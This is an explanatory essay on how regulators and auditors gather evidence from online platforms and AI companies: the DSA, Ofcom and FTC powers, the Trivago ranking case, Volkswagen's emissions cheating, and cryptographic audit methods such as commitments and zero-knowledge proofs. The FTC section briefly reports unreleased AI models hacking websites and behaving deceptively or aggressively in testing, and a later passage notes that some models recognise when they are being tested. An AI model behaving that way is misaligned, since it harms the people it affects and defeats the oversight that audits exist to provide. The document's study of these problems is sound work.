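The Commission usually begins with written questions. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but it must answer if the Commission issues a formal decision. In either case, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for intentionally or negligently giving a false or misleading answer, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. The Commission can also question other businesses that may know something about a suspected breach, including the company's auditors.

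The 1% limit can give a company a reason to lie, because the breach itself can cost 6%. Suppose an honest answer would lead to the full 6% fine, while a lie would cost 7% if the Commission discovered it and nothing if it didn't. Lying would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 86%. Real fines are usually far below the maximum, but the example shows why a regulator needs ways to check the answers. In the UK, the maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is more. Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023* explains that senior managers can also be criminally liable in some situations, for example if they don't make sure that their company complies with Ofcom's demands for information. This gives the people who approve the answers a personal reason to be truthful.

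Ofcom can also make a company generate information that it does not already have. If a platform has never counted how many children saw a certain kind of video, Ofcom can require it to do so.

Orders to preserve documents forbid a company from deleting evidence while a regulator decides what to ask for. In December 2024, after Romania's presidential vote, the Commission ordered TikTok to keep data on election risks. Ofcom's power is much narrower. The regulator can order services to keep a child's data unaltered after the child has died, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*.

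Under the DSA, companies must also explain how their algorithms work and give the Commission access to them. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommender system and any recent changes to it. Such explanations come from the company itself, so the Commission may need to check them against the code and the data, and it can appoint outside experts to help.

Documents often leave unclear what staff knew, and interviews can reveal it. The Commission can interview only people who consent, except during an inspection, when its officials may question any member of staff. If an employee gives a wrong answer, the company must correct it by a deadline or risk a fine. Ofcom can require people to attend an interview.

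In an inspection, Commission officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and demand access to its IT systems. If the company resists, national police may help. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the order is authentic and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can't question whether the inspection is necessary, and only the EU's own court can rule on whether it is lawful.

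Ofcom has the clearest power to run live tests. Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it can require a company to perform a test and show Ofcom's staff the results remotely in real time. For example, Ofcom could have a platform run its recommender for accounts registered to 13-year-olds, then count the recommended videos about self-harm. The DSA gives the Commission no separate power of this kind, though the Commission could use its access to databases and algorithms to design a similar test.

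Ofcom plans to use the power cautiously. According to Bristows' *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers*, companies may run a test in a test environment if they have one, and Ofcom will usually discuss the criteria for any test dataset well in advance. Ofcom expects screen sharing will generally be enough for remote viewing. These choices protect users and keep the live service running, but they give companies time to prepare, and the test environment might not behave like the live service.

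When Ofcom needs outside expertise, it can commission a report from a "skilled person". It either appoints the expert itself or makes the company hire one that Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays in both cases. The company's contractors and its current and former staff must give the expert any help reasonably needed for the report. These rights put the expert in a much stronger position than FTI was in with X.

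### Inside Trivago's ranking algorithm

An Australian case shows in unusual public detail what access to an algorithm can reveal. Mumbrella's *Trivago loses appeal in ACCC case* reports that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the hotel comparison site Trivago in August 2018. Trivago's television advertisements had promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, its website showed one offer in large green type, next to several less prominent ones. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time someone clicked one of their offers, and the ACCC alleged that Trivago chose the green offer mainly by the size of this fee.

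In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), heard in the Federal Court of Australia, each side called a computer science expert. According to the judgment, the experts worked from source code, written descriptions of the algorithm and Trivago's data for three dates in four cities. The data included offers that Trivago had hidden from users because the booking site's fee was too low. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, did not at first have the weights that the algorithm gave to each factor, so he reverse-engineered the algorithm. Trivago's expert, Professor Parkes, had the actual weights.

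They agreed that Trivago had chosen a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. The green offer cost at most 1% more than the cheapest in 63.1% of listings, and over 10% more in about 11%. When the green offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest one 95.9% of the time.

The experts disagreed about which factor mattered most. Bajanov put the relative importance of the fee at 53% to 59% and the price at no more than 1%. Parkes put the price at 46% to 60% and the fee at 34% to 45%. Both had calculated correctly, but they had measured different things. Bajanov measured what distinguished the winning offers from the losing ones in the real data, while Parkes measured what would happen if a booking site changed its price or fee. Suppose five sites offer a room for $200 and differ only in their fees. The fee decides which one wins, so the price appears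 not to matter, but a site that raised its price to $300 would probably lose.

The judge did not have to choose between the two methods, because the fee was a very significant factor even by Parkes's measure. He held that the hidden offers alone made the promise of the cheapest rates misleading, since the best deal sometimes never appeared. He also relied on the 66.8% figure to find that promise misleading, along with the impression that the green offer was either the cheapest or better in some other way.

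Trivago argued that higher fees might signal better offers, such as ones with free breakfast. The judge was not persuaded, because neither expert could see how booking sites decided what to bid and Parkes had not put a value on the extras. Trivago also said that one input to the algorithm measured the quality of a booking site's web page. The judge did not accept this, because the experts had not been able to analyse how Trivago calculated the input and no Trivago employee gave evidence. Some auditors of large platforms accepted managers' explanations much more readily.

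The court also used evidence from outside the algorithm. Trivago had told the ACCC, in reply to a written demand, that users clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions but opened the fuller list of deals in only 4.7 million. An employee had written in an internal email that changing the font sizes or colours of prices significantly affected users' behaviour. An outsider could have copied the visible prices from the website, but would have missed the hidden offers, the fees and the email.

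The court was able to rule publicly without revealing Trivago's secrets because the experts testified in closed court and the judge left the confidential details out of his written reasons. Three days of data could not establish the exact percentage for the almost three years in dispute, but the ACCC only needed to show that Trivago's claims were misleading. Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020 (Federal Court of Australia, *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, 2020), and the court later ordered it to pay A$44.7 million (ACCC, *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*).

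### Documents and tests in the Commission's cases

The European Commission discloses much less about its evidence, except in its published decision against X. In two cases from 2025, it used tests to examine faults that were visible from outside. In May, it criticised TikTok's advertising library after testing the company's tools and reading internal documents. In July, it made preliminary findings against Temu, an online marketplace, based partly on a mystery-shopping exercise. The exercise indicated that shoppers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics.

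The cases from 2026 seem to depend more on documents. In February the European Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Investigators cited internal documents and scientific research, according to Particle.news's *EU Finds TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act*. Internal records of compulsive use among TikTok's users would be much stronger evidence about TikTok than general research on infinite scroll, but the public can't yet see what the documents contain.

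TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*. In November 2026 the Commission added that TikTok's For You feed risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called this "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

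On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. It said millions of these ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission also found that Meta had not done enough to detect the fake accounts behind high volumes of scam ads, or to help users report them.

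The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence: public material from outside the company, Meta's replies to information requests, complaints received through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, and "internal responses". The Commission has not explained that last term, which may or may not mean internal documents. The Commission lists no tests of its own. The consumer organisation BEUC had also sent it evidence and asked it to speed up, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026).

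The Commission needed no secret evidence for one of its central findings, where its advantage over the auditor was partly that it was willing to reach a conclusion. It read Meta's first four annual risk assessments and found that the risk of scam ads had stayed largely unchanged, which suggested to it that Meta had not learned from experience. Facebook's auditor, EY, could also have read the first assessment, but it gave no opinion on systemic risks in 2024 because the Commission was already investigating.

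The Commission could test its finding on detection by asking Meta to run its detection software on a sample of known scam ads and count how many the software missed. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and says it fights scams, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision.

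### The FTC and the AI companies

The US has no equivalent of the DSA, but the FTC can act against false claims in most industries under a law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. The rule can therefore apply to a literally true statement, such as an accurate test score for a model that customers can't obtain. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

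The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. That is how Facebook's 2012 settlement led to its $5 billion fine in 2019.

In the summer of 2026, the FTC began investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible harm to consumers. In October it sent both companies civil subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. With both marketing material and incident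 records, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time.

The FTC also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, according to CBS reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR might hold records that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

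Neither company immediately responded when CBS asked for comment on the investigation in September. Anthropic has since said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. In the filing for its planned share sale, it also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. These warnings tell investors about the company's prospects, but do little to show whether its claims to customers were accurate. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it had not identified any particular claim as false.

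### Small teams and slow cases

Regulators have few specialists for the number of services they oversee. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a technical unit in Seville that supports the Commission, opened in 2023 with about 30 staff. Ofcom had about 350 people working on online safety at the end of that year and has hired more since. But the Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, according to ITPro's *New Ofcom guidelines show it's getting tougher on big tech*, which is nearly 300 for each person Ofcom had in 2023. Most are small and need little attention. The Commission supervises only 28 very large services, but a single platform could assign more engineers to a dispute than the centre had when it opened.

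Cases also take years. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding*. It took almost two years to reach preliminary findings on addictive design, and more than two and a half to reach those on the For You feed. The Meta investigation, which began in April 2024, took about two years and seven months to reach that stage. In Australia, more than five years passed between the start of the conduct at issue and Trivago's penalty. The website went through four versions in the period the court examined, and the judge had to consider each separately.

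Some of this delay comes from giving companies a fair chance to reply. In urgent cases where users are at risk of serious damage, the DSA lets the Commission order temporary measures before it finishes investigating. The Commission can also settle a case quickly by accepting binding promises from the company. It can reopen the case if the company's information later proves false or incomplete.

Companies can challenge a regulator's authority in court, as well as its findings. Zalando, Amazon and several pornography sites have challenged their designation under the DSA's strictest rules. Peers reports that Zalando lost in September 2025 and has appealed, that Stripchat lost in October 2026, and that three other pornography companies are awaiting rulings. Amazon briefly won permission to delay publishing information about its advertisers, but a higher court overturned that decision. So far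 these cases have taken up the Commission's time but have not removed its main powers.

### Political pressure and abuse

Political pressure can make a regulator too lenient or too harsh. The Commission enforces the DSA while negotiating trade with the US, whose government is supporting X in court. In December 2025 the US barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the DSA, from entering the country. Such pressure gives the Commission a reason to delay or soften decisions against American companies, though the Commission still fined X and brought its findings against Meta.

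Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US FTC, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force. The week before the subpoenas, the task force ordered the whole industry to report incidents immediately, in response to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The demand for testimony came on the day Anthropic presented its share sale to investors. This is weak evidence of bias, because the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and the safety incidents gave it good reason to investigate, though Curi considers the timing apparent confirmation of Anthropic's warning about disproportionate scrutiny. News of the investigation also came only a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

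The evidence of abuse is stronger in an earlier FTC case. In 2025 the agency demanded documents from Media Matters, a campaign group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. That August, a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An investigation can be costly and intimidating even if it never leads to a charge, so companies and their critics need a way to challenge a demand early.

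Access to systems that rank or remove speech carries a similar danger, because an official who can inspect a ranking system could also press the company to make certain views less visible. The DSA requires platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse", a phrase broad enough for a government to use against its opponents. As a partial safeguard, British law requires Ofcom to obtain a skilled person's report before it can order a service to use technology against terrorist or child abuse content (*Online Safety Act 2023*, section 122). But Ofcom chooses the expert and doesn't have to follow the report.

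Regulators could also misuse personal data. The part of the act headed *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* lets Ofcom ask for information about a named individual's use of a service. This could help establish what a child saw before their death, but a government could use the same power to monitor a journalist. British law requires Ofcom's demands to be proportionate. In the EU, regulators may use data obtained under Article 40 only to check compliance with the DSA, and must take account of users' rights, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* sets out.

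These limits work only if courts enforce them. Regulators can reduce the risk further by collecting less data, for instance by having the company run a test and show them only the totals. A regulator that never receives individual records can't leak them or use them against anyone. But it also can't check the totals itself, so it has to trust the company to run the test honestly.

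## Can a check be built that a company cannot fake?

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company that passed an official test by cheating. It sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the US with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

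The people who exposed this were studying whether diesel cars could be clean on real roads, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to answer that question for European governments. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars around California in spring 2013 with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both were below the limit in the laboratory. The university's news service, WVU Today (2015), identified the two as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit on most routes, which suggests that the equipment worked and that a diesel car could comply.

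The contract for the tests was worth about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who carried them out. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

The road tests could not show why the cars behaved so differently in the laboratory. A timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), dates the final report to May 2014 and Volkswagen's admission to 3 September 2015, almost 16 months later. Volkswagen made the admission only after the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, had demanded an explanation (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

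An online service can cheat in the same way if the company knows which questions come from an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its ad library. Meta then reportedly ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads it found, so the regulators' searches no longer showed how many scams everyone else in Japan was seeing. Meta's special leaderboard version of Llama 4 also differed from the real product. Some AI models can now recognise a test without any help from the company.

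### How much an auditor can learn by asking questions

Researchers have worked out what outsiders can establish from a system's answers alone when the company is willing to cheat. They usually study a system that answers yes or no, such as software that approves loans, and measure the gap between two groups' approval rates.

Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women, and a lender's real gap is 6. The regulator sends in 200 applications from men and 200 from women. Each answer that the lender changes moves one group's approval rate by half a point, so it can pass by changing just two answers out of 400. The general rule is:

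changed answers needed ≥ (real gap − permitted gap) × number of questions about the smaller group

The regulator can plant questions to which it already knows the lender's real answers, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the lender changes one of those answers, the regulator catches it. But if five of the 400 questions are planted and the lender recognises one planted question in five, the regulator has only about a 2% chance of catching it.

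An auditor can also look for implausible answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has examples with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the company gets too many wrong. The paper proves that a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Public test datasets are therefore useless for this purpose, and auditors have to keep their examples secret.

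A company can still cheat to some extent even when the examples are secret. In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the researchers increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the company became unable to hide any gap on one easy task, recognising whether a person was smiling. On the other tasks it could still hide part of the gap, because even good models often got them wrong and a false answer looked like an ordinary mistake. The best way to choose which answers to falsify was a standard technique for making models fairer, which a company could have used to treat its real customers fairly instead.

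A company can also answer every question honestly and replace the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the new model must repeat the old answers if the auditor asks the same questions again, but can do anything else. For a model flexible enough to fit any set of answers, they proved that the possible values of the new gap cover a range of:

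range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The gap in approval rates can run from −1, where everyone in group B and no one in group A is approved, to +1, where the reverse is true, so the widest possible range is 2. If the auditor has tested a tenth of all possible applicants in each group, the range is still 1.8. No strategy for choosing applicants can do better than picking them at random, because the range depends only on how many in each group the auditor has tested.

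This is a worst case. A lender that rejected every woman outside the audit would soon get complaints, and the auditor could come back with new questions. In experiments with real data, a company had much less room to cheat with a simple model than with a flexible one, at least on the larger datasets. But the large models that companies now use are flexible. An auditor limited to black-box questions can prove that a company broke a rule, but not that it follows the rule when nobody is checking. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that regulators need more than black-box access.

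### Hiding the questions that count

If the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will use, it has to falsify many more of them. In the method that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose, the auditor and the company first agree on a large set of questions, say 2,000 loan applications. The company records its answers and sends the auditor a short code that prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then picks 400 questions at random and retrieves only those answers.

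The retrieval uses a technique called private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request that marks one entry in the list. The company's computer combines the still-encrypted request with the whole list and sends back a result that only the auditor can read. The company never learns which entry the auditor wanted, and the auditor sees only the 400 answers, which helps protect the model as a trade secret. In tests, a single retrieval from an eight-gigabyte list took less than four seconds.

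By the paper's formulas, a lender with equal numbers of men and women in the list could be 95% sure of hiding its extra percentage point if it changed 220 of the 2,000 answers. The regulator's five planted questions would then catch it about 37% of the time, up from 2%. This comparison is somewhat generous to the method, because fewer than 220 changes might be enough. A lender willing to accept an even chance of failing could change about ten answers, the same proportion as two in 400. In calculations on three real datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection. That chance stayed very small, even with 50 planted questions, where one group made up only 8% of the data.

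The company also still knows it is being audited, so it could answer all 2,000 questions with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Only the planted questions would reveal this, and only if the auditor got the expected answers from the ordinary public service. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in the same way, so an auditor should collect as many planted questions as it can.

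### Fixing the records before anyone picks a sample

Some audits examine records, such as a log of moderation decisions. A company could see which records the auditor wants and correct those before handing them over, but a cryptographic commitment prevents this.

The company runs the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The company publishes the code before the auditor chooses which records to examine. If the company later alters a record, the log will no longer match the published code.

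With a single code for the whole file, the auditor would need the whole file to check it. Companies can avoid this with a hash tree. They hash each record separately, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one code remains. To show that a record belongs to a log of a million records, the company gives the auditor that record and about 20 intermediate codes. The company also adds a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and test the guess against the code.

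Suppose the company falsified 1% of the records before publishing the code. The auditor picks 300 at random and compares each with independent evidence, such as the notice that a user received when the platform removed a post. The chance that all 300 are genuine is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 1% of the records in a company's log are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is about the same whether the log holds a hundred thousand records or ten million, but it depends heavily on the share of false records. If the company falsified only one in a thousand, 300 checks would miss them all about 74% of the time, and the auditor would need nearly 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

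The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record. A commitment can't help the auditor do this, because a record that was already false when the company published the code will still match it. The company must also commit before it learns which records the auditor has selected. Otherwise, it needs to correct only those 300 records, and the auditor will find nothing wrong. Regular commitments, for example at the end of every month, would stop a company from rewriting its log after a scandal, when it has the strongest reason to do so.

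### Proving which model produced an answer

A company can commit to an AI model in the same way, by publishing a hash of its weights. A zero-knowledge proof can then show an auditor that a particular answer came from that model, without revealing the weights.

The company's software makes a proof by translating the model's calculation into a long list of equations. For example, to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, the software supplies the remainder, 2. The equations require that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5. A wrong result would break at least one equation. The proof shows that every equation holds and that the weights in them match the published hash, without revealing the weights.

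Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that extends this to training. The company commits to its training data and its final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send a question in the form of a program. The company runs the program on the committed data and weights, and returns the result with a proof that it ran the program correctly. The researchers estimated what several audits would cost in rented computing time:

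| Question | Size of the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a film recommender rank an item lower than its own model implies? (accurate to 5 percentage points) | 600 comparisons | $0.42 |
| The same question (accurate to 1 percentage point) | 14,979 comparisons | $10.59 |
| Does the training data contain images similar to a copyright holder's? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | Two training runs on about 900,000 film ratings | $8,456 |

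Making the ranking estimate five times more precise takes 25 times as many comparisons and costs 25 times as much. Checking a proof takes only about a hundredth of a second. The simplified arithmetic that the proofs require reduced the models' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points on three sets of images.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for its financial audit. The comparison favors ZkAudit, since a financial audit covers a whole company and this one covered a small film recommender. Proving a single training step on one image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision. At the faster speed, one machine would need about a year and a half to prove one pass through a million images.

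Twitter's ranking system was a more realistic test case. In March 2023 the company published the code of its recommendation algorithm but, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted, not the trained models that decide how to rank tweets or the data behind them. Outsiders could read the code but couldn't tell whether Twitter was really using it. *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang, 2023) showed how the company could commit to its main ranking model and prove that the model had produced a particular score for a particular user and tweet. The method would have let Twitter keep the model's weights secret, which it had good reason to do because they could reveal information about its users. But that September, in a post on X announcing a faster system, Kang wrote that verifying the Twitter model had taken six hours, which he considered too slow in practice.

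Model size is still the main obstacle. Kang's group could produce proofs for GPT-2, an early language model, by May 2023. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) found that proofs still required too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Proofs of training are further behind, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, describes researchers as only beginning to build prototypes of them.

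A company could instead prove only a sample of its answers. It would commit to its model and to a log of all its answers, and the auditor would then demand proofs for 300 answers chosen at random. If a different model had produced 1% of the answers, the auditor would again have about a 95% chance of finding out. Even if each proof took six hours, 75 machines could finish the work in a day. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares several methods and similarly recommends sampling for services that produce a constant stream of answers. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the checker wants to rely on cryptography alone.

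### Checking what a model learned from

Claims about training data are hard to test from outside because a model's answers rarely reveal everything it learned from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a check that needs less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and can handle larger models, but gives weaker guarantees. The company hands over the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The auditor looks for signs that the training did not happen as the company described.

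One sign comes from the way models memorise. For each piece of training data, the auditor calculates:

memorisation = average error on data the model never saw − error on this piece

A model usually performs best on the data it was trained on most recently, and this advantage gradually fades. If the company says it trained the model on certain articles between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, memorisation of those articles should jump at the sixth. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. The researchers found the pattern in a version of GPT-2 they trained themselves and in published models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger models.

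The auditor can also repeat part of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the company listed, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences, but hidden extra data produces a noticeably larger difference.

A dishonest company might instead look for a false dataset that leads to the same final model. To prevent this, the method uses a hash of the whole dataset to set the model's random starting point and the order of the training data. Changing a single item changes both, so the company can't adjust the data to steer the training towards a chosen result.

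The memorisation and ordering tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training if the auditor examines 1% of the data. The GPT-2 training run had 18 segments, so also repeating one of them would add between 5% and 6%.

These tests caught several kinds of cheating, including checkpoints spliced together from two training runs and segments in which the company had secretly skipped some of the data. They are worse at catching small additions of data. The memorisation test can't detect undisclosed data, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. A large addition to one segment changes the model suspiciously fast, so the auditor knows which part to repeat. But if a company hides modest amounts in 3 of the 18 segments and the auditor repeats 3 segments at random, the auditor will miss all of the affected segments about 56% of the time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that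 their method can't yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only a few documents among millions.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody can list the data from those attempts in advance. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training chatbots, so the method would leave an important stage unchecked. The auditor also has to see the company's data, code and weights, which many companies would refuse to hand over. The researchers suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

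### Running an audit without seeing the data

Vetted researchers under the DSA may have to work in a secure environment that stops them from taking the data away. Some newer systems also stop the auditor from seeing the raw data. Typically, the company provides an artificial dataset with the same structure as the real one, and the auditor writes a program and tests it on the artificial data. The company checks that the program won't extract anyone's private records, then runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

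OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* describes a planned pilot to test whether outside researchers could study Twitter's algorithms without access to the underlying data or models. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The announcement is good evidence that a large platform was willing to try this, but it reported no findings about the algorithms.

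This arrangement protects privacy well but gives the company a chance to cheat. The company can see from the auditor's program exactly what the auditor wants to measure, and it could adjust the data before running the program. Publishing a commitment to the data before receiving the program would prevent this. The auditor would still need evidence that the company had run the right program on the committed data.

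Secure hardware can provide that evidence without the heavy computation a zero-knowledge proof requires. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't normally look into or alter. The processor can sign a statement that identifies which program and which model it ran. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, researchers have already proposed running AI safety tests this way, so that outsiders could confirm which model was tested and that nobody had changed the result. But everyone has to trust the company that made the processor, and the company being audited often keeps the machine in its own building, where it can try to break into the sealed area.

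*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by a large group of specialists, concluded that no combination of methods could yet rule out serious deception by a frontier AI company. It gave both technical and organisational reasons. An audit that could rule out such deception would have to cover the company's staff and decisions, and no hash or proof can establish what managers discussed in a meeting.

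### Missing data and the wrong question

All these methods start from data that the company supplies, and none can show that the data is complete and true. Facebook could have published a commitment to the dataset that left out half of its American users. Researchers could then have obtained valid proofs of every calculation and still overestimated the share of clicks that went to fake news. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list manipulation of the data itself among ZkAudit's limitations.

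ZkAudit's copyright audit has a similar but narrower gap. A company can start with a public model that someone else trained, and ZkAudit proves only the training that follows. The company could therefore truthfully prove that its own training data contained nothing similar to a photographer's pictures, even if the public model had been trained on them.

Outsiders can test whether a log is complete if they hold records of their own, such as users' notes of the posts they reported. A platform could make this check easier by giving users a receipt for each report and publishing a monthly commitment to its log of reports. Users could then check that the log included their reports. But the method works only for events that someone outside the company witnessed. It couldn't reveal that a safety test had been left out of a log, because no outsider would have a receipt for the test.

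A company can also give a valid proof that doesn't establish what the auditor wanted to know. ZkAudit's copyright check depends on a program that tests whether two pictures are similar. If the program detects only near-identical copies, the company can prove that its training data contains none, even if the data is full of cropped or recoloured ones. The auditor chooses the program, so this is the auditor's mistake, and the company can benefit from it without cheating.

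Volkswagen could have committed to its engine software and proved that every car in the laboratory ran it unaltered. The proof would have been valid, because the cheating was built into the software Volkswagen had installed. An auditor with access to the code might have found the cheating by simulating an ordinary drive, but only if the auditor had thought to try one. The engineers from West Virginia found it by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, whereas the official test measured them only in a laboratory.

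## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

Volkswagen neither chose nor paid the engineers who tested its cars on Californian roads, but most auditors are chosen and paid by the company they audit, which can replace them the following year. This is how audits under the DSA work. An auditor who reports a serious failure may therefore lose the client and deter others. X replaced FTI after FTI found that X had not met nine obligations, though the company may have had other reasons.

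Letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can distort the audit even if nobody offers a bribe. The company can ask several firms how they would interpret a vague duty and hire the one with the most convenient answer. Auditors can also save money by testing less, since a client who wants a clean report is unlikely to complain. Careful auditors then lose business because they charge more and find more problems.

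### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which tested a different way of hiring auditors for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants there to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

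As safeguards, the system required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

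The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

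Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust from boilers. The re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, so the plants passed without their readings looking suspiciously low.

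| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

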